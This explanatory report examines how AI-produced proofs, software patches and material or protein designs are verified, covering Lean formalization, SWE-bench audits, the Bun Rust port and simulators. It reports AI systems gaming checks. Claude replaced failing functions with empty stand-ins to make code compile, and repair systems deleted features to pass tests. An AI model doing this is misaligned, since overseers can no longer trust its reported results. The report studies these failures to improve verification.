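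They also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their proof uses definitions like the one in the textbook example, where a number exists only if some equation has no solution. No program can decide in every case whether such a number exists, even if it could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. This result is about the worst cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often a system mistranslates an ordinary theorem.

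### Which version of an Erdős problem was solved

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, often in a sentence or two, and a website now collects them. Such short statements can be read in different ways, some much easier to solve than others. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had proved problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says the proof settled one version of the problem, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that version. People on the website's forum worked out which version was intended, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version. This worked, and the problem became the first in the collection recognized as solved autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution in the literature.

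Lean could not have settled which version Erdős meant, since both are legitimate theorems. Clearly labeling a variant can prevent confusion. *Counterexamples to a dimension-free variant of Erdős's diameter conjecture for separated distances* (2026) refutes a variant, calls it one in the title, and thanks the mathematician Thomas Bloom for discussing the quantifiers in Erdős's wording.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind searched for solutions to Erdős problems, only 13 of the 200 candidates its graders marked (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". The paper, which describes a system for formalizing research papers, presents complete Lean proofs as the way to close the gap between candidate solutions and meaningfully correct ones. Requiring such proofs would catch faulty arguments, but not a valid solution to a misreading that makes the problem easy.

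### How often automatic formalization goes wrong

There are few good estimates of how often formal statements fail to match the originals, partly because an expert in both Lean and the subject has to compare each pair. Most published figures instead measure how much a system proved. For example, *LeanMarathon*'s system proved all seven target theorems from two papers, but that completion rate doesn't show whether the formal statements matched the theorems in the papers.

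A project by Meta shows how far formal statements can diverge from the intended ones. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the result. For one book, Meta reported having formalized 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy looked for a statement without a fatal error, found none, and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the proved part of the algebraic geometry book, about 60% of it, was exactly what Mathlib already contained. These are comments from a discussion, not a systematic audit, but they show that Meta's own checks, which relied mainly on other AI systems, missed a great deal.

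According to the OpenAI release, 38 of 290 formalizations (13%) don't state the paper's main theorem. Some were unfinished, so the rate of mistranslation could be lower. It could also be higher, because a statement that looks right may depend on a wrong definition.

### Ways to check a statement

The safest course is for someone other than the proposer to settle the formal statement before the search begins. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* does this for 50 of its 68 conjectures, which contributors to Formal Conjectures had already formalized. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an automatic system translated the other 18 and that one of the benchmark's authors reviewed each translation. Problems on Lean's public leaderboard are reviewed before they are added, with preference given to those that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib.

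A statement fixed in advance may still need changes. One Erdős problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. The statement in Formal Conjectures requires finding the number, which doesn't suit a benchmark where each task is to prove or disprove something, so *FrontierMath Erdős* uses three conjectures, one for each value.

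If the formal statement comes with the proof, a person has to compare that statement with the original. In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalizing a paper in algebra. This exposed gaps in two of the paper's arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that when the finished code was compared with the manuscript, two branches of the main theorem still depended on assumptions that weren't in the manuscript. Further work removed those assumptions. A list of axioms won't show added assumptions if they are written as conditions of the theorem, because Lean doesn't count those as axioms.

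*PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each condition of a Lean theorem next to the corresponding assumption in the source paper, and marks any that the paper leaves implicit. The source paper's author can then check the conditions without reading the proof. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Its README matches each numbered result with its Lean counterpart and lists the differences in form, such as explicit constants in place of approximate growth rates.

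When a Lean statement differs from the published theorem, the mistake is sometimes in the published version. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) explains that formalizing a theorem behind MIP* = RE, a major result on quantum computing, revealed a typographical error in one of its conditions. The printed condition was k ≥ md, but a later step needs k ≥ 400md. The formal version had to depart from the published theorem because a word-for-word translation would have copied the error.

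Sanity lemmas are small facts that must follow if a definition or statement is right. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem should immediately give the case n = 3, but the version that requires only one suitable exponent doesn't. In the textbook example, a useful lemma would be that n has the property that defines it, which can't be proved in Lean for the default value of 0. Sanity lemmas take little work to write, but there seems to be little published evidence on how many errors they catch.

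Definitions can also be tested on known cases. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of it that gives another number is wrong. A whole checking procedure can be tested the same way. *KAPPA* (2026) used Lean and language-model agents to check three statistics papers with known errors. It missed none of the published errors and raised no false alarms. In one paper, it found that the proof of a lemma used a condition the lemma didn't assume, and showed in Lean that the conclusion held without it, as the published correction says. But three papers are a small sample, and the researchers already knew the correction when they chose the scope of one case.

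Another option is for two people or systems to formalize the statement independently and then prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Two language models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so it helps if at least one of the translators is a person. The comparison should happen before anyone has proved the theorem, because any two proved statements are equivalent in Lean, even if they are unrelated, since a proved statement follows from any other.

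## Accepting a software change because the tests pass

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. A bug report describes a fault in ordinary language, and a patch counts as a fix if it passes a set of tests. The tests are the only specification the verifier enforces.

This function divides a bill, in cents, among n people:

```
def split(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

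The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so `split(100, 3)` returns 33, 33, 33 and loses a cent. A user asks for shares that add up to the total and are as equal as possible. The project already has a test that expects 30, 30, 30 from `split(90, 3)`, and a maintainer adds one that expects 34, 33, 33 from `split(100, 3)`. A language model proposes this patch, in which `%` gives the remainder:

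```
def split(total, n):
    shares = [total // n] * n
    if total % n != 0:
        shares[0] += 1
    return shares
```

Both tests pass. Together they run every line and both branches of the `if`, so a coverage report would show 100%. But the patch never adds more than one cent, so `split(101, 3)` returns 34, 33, 33, which is a cent short. Programmers say such a patch overfits the tests, meaning it works on the inputs they contain and fails on others. Overfitting can happen unintentionally and is a separate problem from trying to fool the tests.

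The same tests also reject correct patches. A patch that gives the spare cent to the last person returns 33, 33, 34. This meets the user's request but fails the second test, which enforces a choice the user didn't specify.

### GenProg and its re-examination

GenProg, a repair program from 2009, is the classic case of overfitting. Its developers later reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They also built Kali, a system that can do little except remove functionality. The table counts defects.

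| System | Reported as fixed | With a patch that gives correct output on the tests | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's count fell from 55 to 18 because of faulty test scripts. Some ignored the patched program's output and checked only that it ended with exit code 0, the usual signal that a program finished normally, so a program that did nothing could pass.

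The drop from 18 to 2 had a different cause. These patches produced the right output on every test, but most did so by removing functionality. Of GenProg's 110 patches that passed properly, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as cutting a block of code or inserting an early return. If a feature crashes and no test needs it to work, removing it makes every test pass. Some deletions removed safety checks and opened new security holes.

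Kali did at least as well as the other three systems, so their more elaborate searches added nothing on these defects. Qi and colleagues still thought Kali's wrong patches were useful, because the deleted line often showed a developer where the fault was.

They then reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed each bad patch. It found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely produce a correct patch. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches. The score also gave the search very little guidance. Most defects came with a single failing test, so a nearly correct candidate scored no better than the original program.

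Language models have largely removed the first limitation, since they can write patches that GenProg could never have assembled, but using a stronger proposer doesn't make the tests more thorough.

### What recent audits measure

SWE-bench is a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a patch for each issue, and the verifier runs tests from the project, including those that came with the original human fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people screened for fairness.

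In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, were broken. The estimate covers all defective tasks, so it isn't a rate of false rejection or false acceptance. A task can be broken because its tests are too strict or because its description leaves out something a solver needs to know. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces such problems to the way open-source projects work. Maintainers and contributors often settle the details in a long discussion, and the tests then check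 the change they agreed on. An outsider who solves the same problem differently can fail, like the patch that gave the spare cent to the last person.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines false acceptance. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were ordinary pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

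The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them, so human review is a noisy verifier too. To adjust for this, METR divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

How many of these patches are false acceptances depends on the goal. Some didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so they count as false acceptances whatever the goal. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to a team that will maintain the code for years but not to one that needs a script to run once.

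METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was widening, but this trend disappeared when the analysis included only models that had been the best of their time.

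As a side check, METR's reviewers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of them. This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI looked for tests that would reject some correct solution, on problems that models kept failing, while METR looked at particular failed patches. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong.

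### A million lines for Bun

The port of Bun shows how much developers can rely on a test suite when it is unusually thorough. Bun runs JavaScript, and its developers had written it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory errors kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler rules out many of these errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the work took eleven days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and most of what is known about the port comes from his account.

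The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests are written in TypeScript and check only Bun's external behavior, so they could run on the Rust version without translation. On Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms. He reports that no test was skipped or deleted, and that he confirmed himself that the tests were actually running.

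In an earlier check, two more instances of Claude looked for faults in every change, seeing only the new code and not the reasoning behind it. They caught, for example, a bug that would have made the program free the same memory twice. The compiler, also an earlier check, was weaker. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions.

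The suite also produced at least one false rejection. One test fed Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and required an error, because the old version ran out of stack space. The Rust version used less stack and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked before the port and then broke), all since fixed. He describes four:

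- In Zig, an assertion always runs the expression inside it. The Rust equivalent drops the whole expression from release builds, and one such expression did necessary work. Live reloading of web pages broke in some cases, but only in release builds.
- Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text. The Rust version crashed on it.
- A placeholder value reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.
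- Color codes in a message could corrupt the text next to them, so a package called oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr".

Each of these errors appeared only with a particular build, input or project size that the many tests apparently didn't include, and none was in Bun's central logic. Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which also makes such errors hard for a reviewer to see.

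After the merge, Sumner's team set up continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, in which a program generates unusual inputs and looks for crashes. A hundred billion runs led to about 15 fixes. The port also had real users by then. Willison (2026) confirmed on 19 July that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained the Rust version, although Bun had so far released that version only through its early-access channel. Heavy use of Claude Code is good evidence that the parts of Bun it relies on work, but much weaker evidence that the rest does.

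On balance the port was a success, since the new version also fixes 128 bugs that exist in the last Zig release. But few projects have a test suite like Bun's, and passing a few hundred tests would justify much less confidence.

### Property-based and differential tests

A property-based test checks a rule that every output must obey on many generated inputs. For `split`, the output must have n shares that add up to the total and differ from each other by at most one cent. The faulty patch breaks this rule whenever the remainder is 2 or more. With n chosen at random from 1 to 10 and a wide range of totals, this happens for about 51% of inputs, so the chance that 20 random inputs all miss the fault is less than one in a million.

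The rule also accepts 33, 33, 34, because it doesn't specify who pays the extra cent. Property-based tests can therefore reduce false rejections as well as false acceptances. Their weakness is that the generator may rarely produce the inputs that expose a bug. Random lists of large numbers almost never contain a repeat, which is why the sorting routine in the first example passed, and random bytes would rarely form the kind of text file that crashed the Rust version of Bun.

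A differential test runs the candidate and a trusted program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. It suits ports and optimizations, where the old version serves as the reference and nobody has to write a separate rule for what counts as correct. AlphaEvolve used one on FlashAttention, a routine for a central calculation in language models. It edited the compiler-generated low-level code and compared every version with the original on random inputs. The resulting routine was 32% faster, and the related code that runs before and after it was 15% faster. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

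A differential test is only as reliable as the old version it uses as a reference. The Bun port copied at least one indexing mistake from the Zig code, and the test would not have flagged it wherever both versions made the same error. Each of the 128 bugs that the new version fixes is also a difference from the old one, so someone would have to separate intended differences from accidental ones.

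### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is. A tool makes small deliberate changes to a program, each producing a "mutant", and runs the tests on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Here is a correct version of `split`:

```
def split(total, n):
    shares = [total // n] * n
    for i in range(total % n):
        shares[i] += 1
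    return shares
```

The table shows how six mutants fare against the two original tests.

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Delete the loop | Caught: 100 cents gives 33, 33, 33 |
| Replace `+= 1` with `-= 1` | Caught: 100 cents gives 32, 33, 33 |
| Replace `range(total % n)` with `range(1)` | Caught: 90 cents gives 31, 30, 30 |
| Replace `range(total % n)` with `range(n)` | Caught: 90 cents gives 31, 31, 31 |
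| Replace `shares[i]` with `shares[0]` | Survives |
| Replace `total % n` with `total % 3` | Survives |

The suite has perfect coverage but scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. The two surviving mutants show that no test has a remainder above 1 or a number of people other than 3. One new test, that `split(10, 4)` returns 3, 3, 2, 2, catches both mutants and raises the score to 100%. It also catches the faulty patch, which returns 3, 2, 2, 2.

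A perfect score isn't always possible, because some changes don't affect the output. For instance, if the loop handed out the spare cents in reverse order, the final list would be the same, and no test could detect the change. Because mutants are small edits to existing code, they also can't reveal a requirement that the program and its tests both omit.

The best time to compute the mutation score is before the search starts, because it rates the tests and not the candidate. In a repair task the correct program doesn't exist yet, but a team can still mutate the working code around the fault. This would have given GenProg's users a useful warning, because if every test still passes after a feature is deleted, the search can also delete that feature without failing a test.

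### Equivalence checking

A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, comparing two such functions on every input would take 585 years. An equivalence checker instead expresses each function's output as a formula of its inputs, then tries to prove that the two formulas always agree. If they don't, it can often produce an input on which they differ.

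No algorithm can settle this question for every pair of programs, so checkers work best on restricted kinds of code. Cryptographic arithmetic suits them because it consists largely of long sequences of simple operations without complicated branching. CryptOpt uses a random search to make such code faster. It starts from the output of Fiat Cryptography, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates computes the right mathematical function. All the major web browsers use code from Fiat Cryptography.

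CryptOpt makes small random changes to a program's processor instructions, such as reordering them, times each version on real hardware and keeps the fastest. An equivalence checker then compares that version with the original program. The developers designed the checker together with the search, so it should never reject a valid program. They proved the checker correct in Rocq, so no one has to trust the search. A language model could replace the random search without weakening the guarantee.

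The proof doesn't cover speed, so CryptOpt has to measure it. Timing tests are noisy, and a program that is fastest on one processor may not be fastest on another.

Verifying that a change is correct also doesn't show how much it adds. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in the part of a Google chip that multiplies matrices. The chip's designers confirmed that the new circuit behaved exactly like the old one, as required. But the software that turns circuit descriptions into chip layouts found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve's change may have added little to the finished chip beyond making the improvement earlier in the design process.

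A builder can sometimes avoid an equivalence check by restricting what a candidate may change. Large matrix multiplications run as many small ones, and the size of the pieces affects speed but not the mathematical result. AlphaEvolve searched only for a rule that picks the sizes, so no candidate could change what the code was supposed to calculate. The evaluator measured running time on half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers had collected, and the other half was held out as a check. The best rule made the multiplications 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

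### Proof against a specification

A proof can cover every input without a reference program. The specification for `split` would require it to return n shares that add up to the total and differ by at most one cent whenever n is at least 1. For C programs, a tool called Frama-C reads such conditions from comments in the code. It derives logical goals that together imply that the program meets its specification, and automatic provers try to prove each one. If a prover runs out of time, the program fails the check even if it is correct.

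*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses Frama-C in an evolutionary search. From a request in ordinary language, a language model writes both the C code and its conditions, then combines and revises earlier attempts. A candidate gets one point if Frama-C accepts its form and another if every goal is proved. The search stops when a candidate has both points. AutoICE achieved this on 90.36% of tasks, compared with 85.36% for the best earlier method. When the requests described what the code should do without stating the conditions, it succeeded on 88.33%, compared with 65%.

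These figures measure the fraction of programs that match their own specifications, whether or not they do what the user asked. Because one model writes both the program and its specification, it could leave out the promise about equal shares. A program that charged the whole bill to one person would then get both points. As with theorems, it is safer if someone other than the proposer writes the specification, or at least reads it.

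### Bugs outside the proof

A program can also fail in parts that no proof covers. lean-zip is a version of the zlib compression software written in Lean, with proofs about its compression algorithm. A programmer who posts as gopiandcode tested the finished tool and found two bugs. One was in the code that reads archive files, where a malicious file could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had verified that code. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run. (The runtime is separate from the kernel that checks proofs.)

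The Hacker News discussion of *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* was mostly about whether the title was fair. Critics said it implied a flaw in the proof, when both bugs were in code the proof didn't cover. By that logic, they argued, a fault in the operating system would count against the proof too. The person who found the bugs replied that users run the whole program, and that someone who loses money to an attack won't care which part was at fault.

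Both points are reasonable, and both support putting the remaining effort into the unverified parts, particularly any code that reads files from strangers. The proof held, so nobody needs to look for errors in the compression algorithm. Developers can also shrink the unverified part. One commenter pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers verify the final machine code, so they don't have to trust the compiler.

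A dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company CE Labs, raises the harder question of whether anyone had checked the proofs. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. In one, a message counter could wrap around to zero, so that the software reused values that must never repeat and exposed messages to attack. CE Labs responded in a post on the strengths and limits of formal verification, saying that no one had yet found a bug in the verified code. It said one of the faults was in an unverified wrapper and another was in a fallback routine.

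Symbolic Software then examined the verified part of libcrux and reported three errors in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*. All three are in the code that implements ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers. The account comes from one party to a bitter argument, but it includes the code.

The simplest error concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them. To expand x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can round by adding half of 2^d before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in the compression formula. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification therefore gives 832 instead of 0. (Symbolic Software slightly exaggerates when it says that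 the results are wrong for every input at all five values of d that it lists, since both formulas give 0 for d = 11 and x = 0.) A sanity lemma that zero expands to zero would have exposed the mistake.

Another part of the specification left out a step in encryption, so it added two quantities in incompatible forms. The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

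In the first two cases the program was right and the specification was wrong, so a real proof that they matched should have been impossible. The build still passed because by default it accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. It skipped the check on the module with the false lemma because that module was on a list of slow ones, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the project that ever turned the full check on. The project's documentation still listed the module as fully verified.

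None of the three errors shows that the released program computes a wrong result, so CE Labs' claim holds in a narrow sense. But the claim depended on calling the code verified, which was not yet true of these modules. A skipped proof in libcrux is equivalent to a leftover `sorry` in Lean. An acceptance rule for verified software should therefore require running the build with every proof check switched on and rejecting the result if any module was skipped.

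## Accepting a design because a simulator predicts it will work

No proof can establish that an alloy will be strong or that a protein will stick to a virus, because these are facts about the physical world. Making and testing every candidate usually takes too long, so many searches rely on a simulator, a program that predicts how a design will behave. The simulator may solve physical equations, replay past records, or be a neural network trained on earlier experiments.

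A design that passes in a simulator will work if the simulator is accurate for designs of that kind. Developers usually test a simulator on designs that people have already made. Those tests give little evidence of its accuracy on very different designs, which a search for something new often proposes.

### How selection inflates a prediction

Suppose a team is looking for a strong alloy among many recipes. The true strengths average 500 megapascals (MPa), with a standard deviation of 20. A simulator predicts each strength with a random error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 20. The team picks the recipe with the highest prediction. That recipe is probably stronger than average, but the simulator probably also overestimated its strength. With these numbers, we should expect half of its predicted lead over the average to be error.

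| Recipes screened | Winner's predicted strength (MPa) | Winner's true strength (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 544 | 522 |
| 100 | 571 | 535 |
| 1,000 | 592 | 546 |
| 10,000 | 609 | 554 |

Screening more recipes still finds stronger alloys, but the chosen alloy falls further short of its predicted strength. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) call this shortfall a "selection tax". They prove that for errors like these, with standard deviation σ, the average shortfall of the candidate with the best prediction out of N is at most 2σ√(ln N), which is 105 MPa for 1,000 recipes.

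Systematic errors can do more harm than random ones. Suppose ten of the 1,000 recipes contain an element the simulator handles badly, so it overrates them by 150 MPa. The typical (root-mean-square) error over all 1,000 recipes rises only from 20 to 25 MPa, but the winner is now almost always one of those ten. On average, its predicted strength is 694 MPa and its true strength is 522 MPa, so the team gets a weaker alloy than if it had left the ten out. A search that generates variations of its highest-rated candidates would make this worse by proposing more recipes with the same element.

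High average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice. Ma and Zhao prove that a simulator can fit the data almost perfectly overall and still pick the worst candidate. To choose well, it has to rank candidates correctly wherever the differences between them matter, especially at the top of the ranking, which matters most to a search.

### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, so those processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve looked for a function that scores each machine for a given job, and Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score. If c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory, the function it found is

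−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when c equals m and to more otherwise. The function therefore favours machines whose free resources are in the same proportion as the job's needs. For a job that needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes, a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 8 processors and 5 gigabytes free scores −4.56, and the job would leave it with 6 free processors but only 1 gigabyte.

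The simulator used snapshots of past workloads and capacity. Google DeepMind then tested the function on held-out recent data. It beat the rule already in production, so Google deployed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results and showed an average gain of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025, the function had been in use for over a year.

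Several things made this simulator trustworthy. Checking whether a job fits on a machine mostly takes addition, so the simulator had to model little physics. The main risk was that new workloads would differ from old ones, which the held-out data tested. The formula has no finely tuned constants that could have overfit the old data. Borg also scores only machines that can run the job, so a bad function could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

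The 0.7% is Google's own figure, and Google DeepMind doesn't explain how it separated the function's effect from other changes in the fleet. Running the function on a random selection of machines first would have allowed a direct comparison with the rest.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

For crystals, the simulator is usually density functional theory (DFT), which uses quantum mechanics to approximate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Materials scientists say such a compound lies on the convex hull.

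This test is biased in the candidate's favour because it compares the compound only with competitors in a database, and a missing competitor can only make the compound look more stable than it is. The calculations also assume absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal.

In 2023 Google DeepMind used a system called GNoME to search for stable crystals. Neural networks selected promising structures, DFT calculated their energies, and the results helped train the next networks. According to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper on GNoME, researchers already knew of 48,000 computationally stable materials, and GNoME predicted up to 2.2 million more. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

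The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make compounds that DFT predicted to be stable. Its targets came from the Materials Project database, and the researchers cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Because each crystal structure produces a characteristic pattern of lines, software could identify the products by fitting calculated patterns to the measured ones. In the original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

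*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined these compounds, along with two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. It estimated that two thirds were probably known materials in which some elements share positions at random. Sodium and potassium, for example, can mix freely in a salt crystal. A database that allows only ordered crystals might list a version in which the two alternate regularly, which would look like a new compound. The A-Lab had defined new compounds as those missing from a standard catalogue of crystals, but the catalogue lacks many known materials, especially disordered ones.

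Leeman and colleagues also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. They argue that an analyst must show both that the target fits the pattern well and that known compounds explain it less well.

In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, the A-Lab's researchers (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They had repeated the analysis by hand, with peer review, and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. The X-ray data for the other four were inconclusive. The researchers also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected total is 36 successes from 57 targets, including partly disordered versions of the predicted crystals.

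The two groups still use different standards. Leeman and colleagues ask whether the predicted ordered crystal formed and was previously unknown, while Szymanski and colleagues accept some disorder and no longer claim that the compounds are new to science. The corrected result shows that a robotic laboratory can often make a compound it has no recipe for, but it isn't evidence that the predictions lead to new materials. Even so, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of automated laboratories, repeats the original figure of 41 new compounds.

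A test from November 2026 addresses novelty more directly. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only eight formed the predicted crystal or another ordered crystal of the same composition. Of those eight, three were already known and three were new by a strict standard. Ten other targets produced disordered versions of the predicted crystal. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

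Success rates vary widely between kinds of material. In earlier work that Di Gianluca and colleagues review, one group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none.

Quick additional checks could have avoided much of the work on the 34 targets. Eleven lay below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted chance of disorder, and had a crystal structure that a fast model predicted would be stable against small vibrations. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the researchers drew these criteria from the same 34 results, so the success rate on new targets will probably be lower.

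### Protein binders

A binder is a protein designed to attach to a target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus. Typically, one program generates the binder's shape and another chooses its sequence of amino acids. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold then predicts how the binder and the target fit together. A design passes this filter if the predictor gives high confidence to the contact between the two and the predicted structure resembles the intended one. The filter's score is a proxy because it doesn't measure how strongly the two proteins bind.

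The score is still informative. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a 2025 meta-analysis, compared laboratory results for 3,766 designs with more than 200 computed features. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) used 3,532 of these designs, of which 391 (11%) bind, to compare filters by average precision. A filter that ranks every binder above every non-binder scores 1 on this measure, and a random ranking scores about 0.11, the share of binders in the data. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, and a combination of three newer predictors scored 0.66.

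Many designs that pass a filter still fail in the laboratory. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) uses a standard AlphaFold-based filter but notes its high rate of false positives. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* (2026) examines failed designs for SARS-CoV-2 binders. AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of these proteins as confidently as those of binders known to work. A binder needs the correct shape, but this check covers only the binder by itself, so it can't show whether the binder will attach to anything.

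No single cutoff separates good designs from bad ones. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) compares filters on 5,227 designs with laboratory results. It reports one common confidence score without a pass mark because the best cutoff depends on the data used to set it. Filters also often limit the distance between the designed and predicted structures, but the same name can refer to different calculations. *ProtDBench* (2026) describes three. One covers the whole complex, one covers only the binder, and one compares the binder's predicted shape with and without the target.

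Some searches use the predictor's score as their objective. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026), for instance, uses a confidence score for the contact between binder and target as the reward. The search then favours designs that the predictor overrates, like the ten alloys, so a high pass rate on the same score is weak evidence of binding. Scoring the finalists with a predictor that was not used in the search gives a fairer estimate.

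Laboratory success rates have nevertheless risen enough that testing a few dozen designs is often sufficient. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, report success rates of 10–100% for their automated system. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview chose which designs to send to the laboratory. Of 1,320 designs for 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Of the designs a model ranked first for a target, 49% bound.

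The higher rate suggests that the ranking helped, although only 43 designs were ranked first. The study tested only designs that scored well enough to be chosen, so it can't show how many working binders the filter rejected. Anthropic was also testing its own models.

### When the experiment is the verifier

A closed-loop laboratory verifies designs with physical experiments instead of a simulator, and uses each result to choose what to try next. In one such laboratory, the A-Lab, the system could propose a different recipe if less than half of the product was the target compound. One recipe for a calcium iron phosphate produced intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The A-Lab found a route through a more reactive intermediate, which raised the yield by about 70%.

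Each check is slow. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about one every 70 minutes. Each sample needed four hours at high temperature, so the lab could keep this pace only by running several at once. At one recipe every 70 minutes, a search with 3,000 evaluations would take almost five months. Thin films made from liquids are faster to produce. LineOne, a system for solar cells, can make and measure an estimated 216 devices in a working day.

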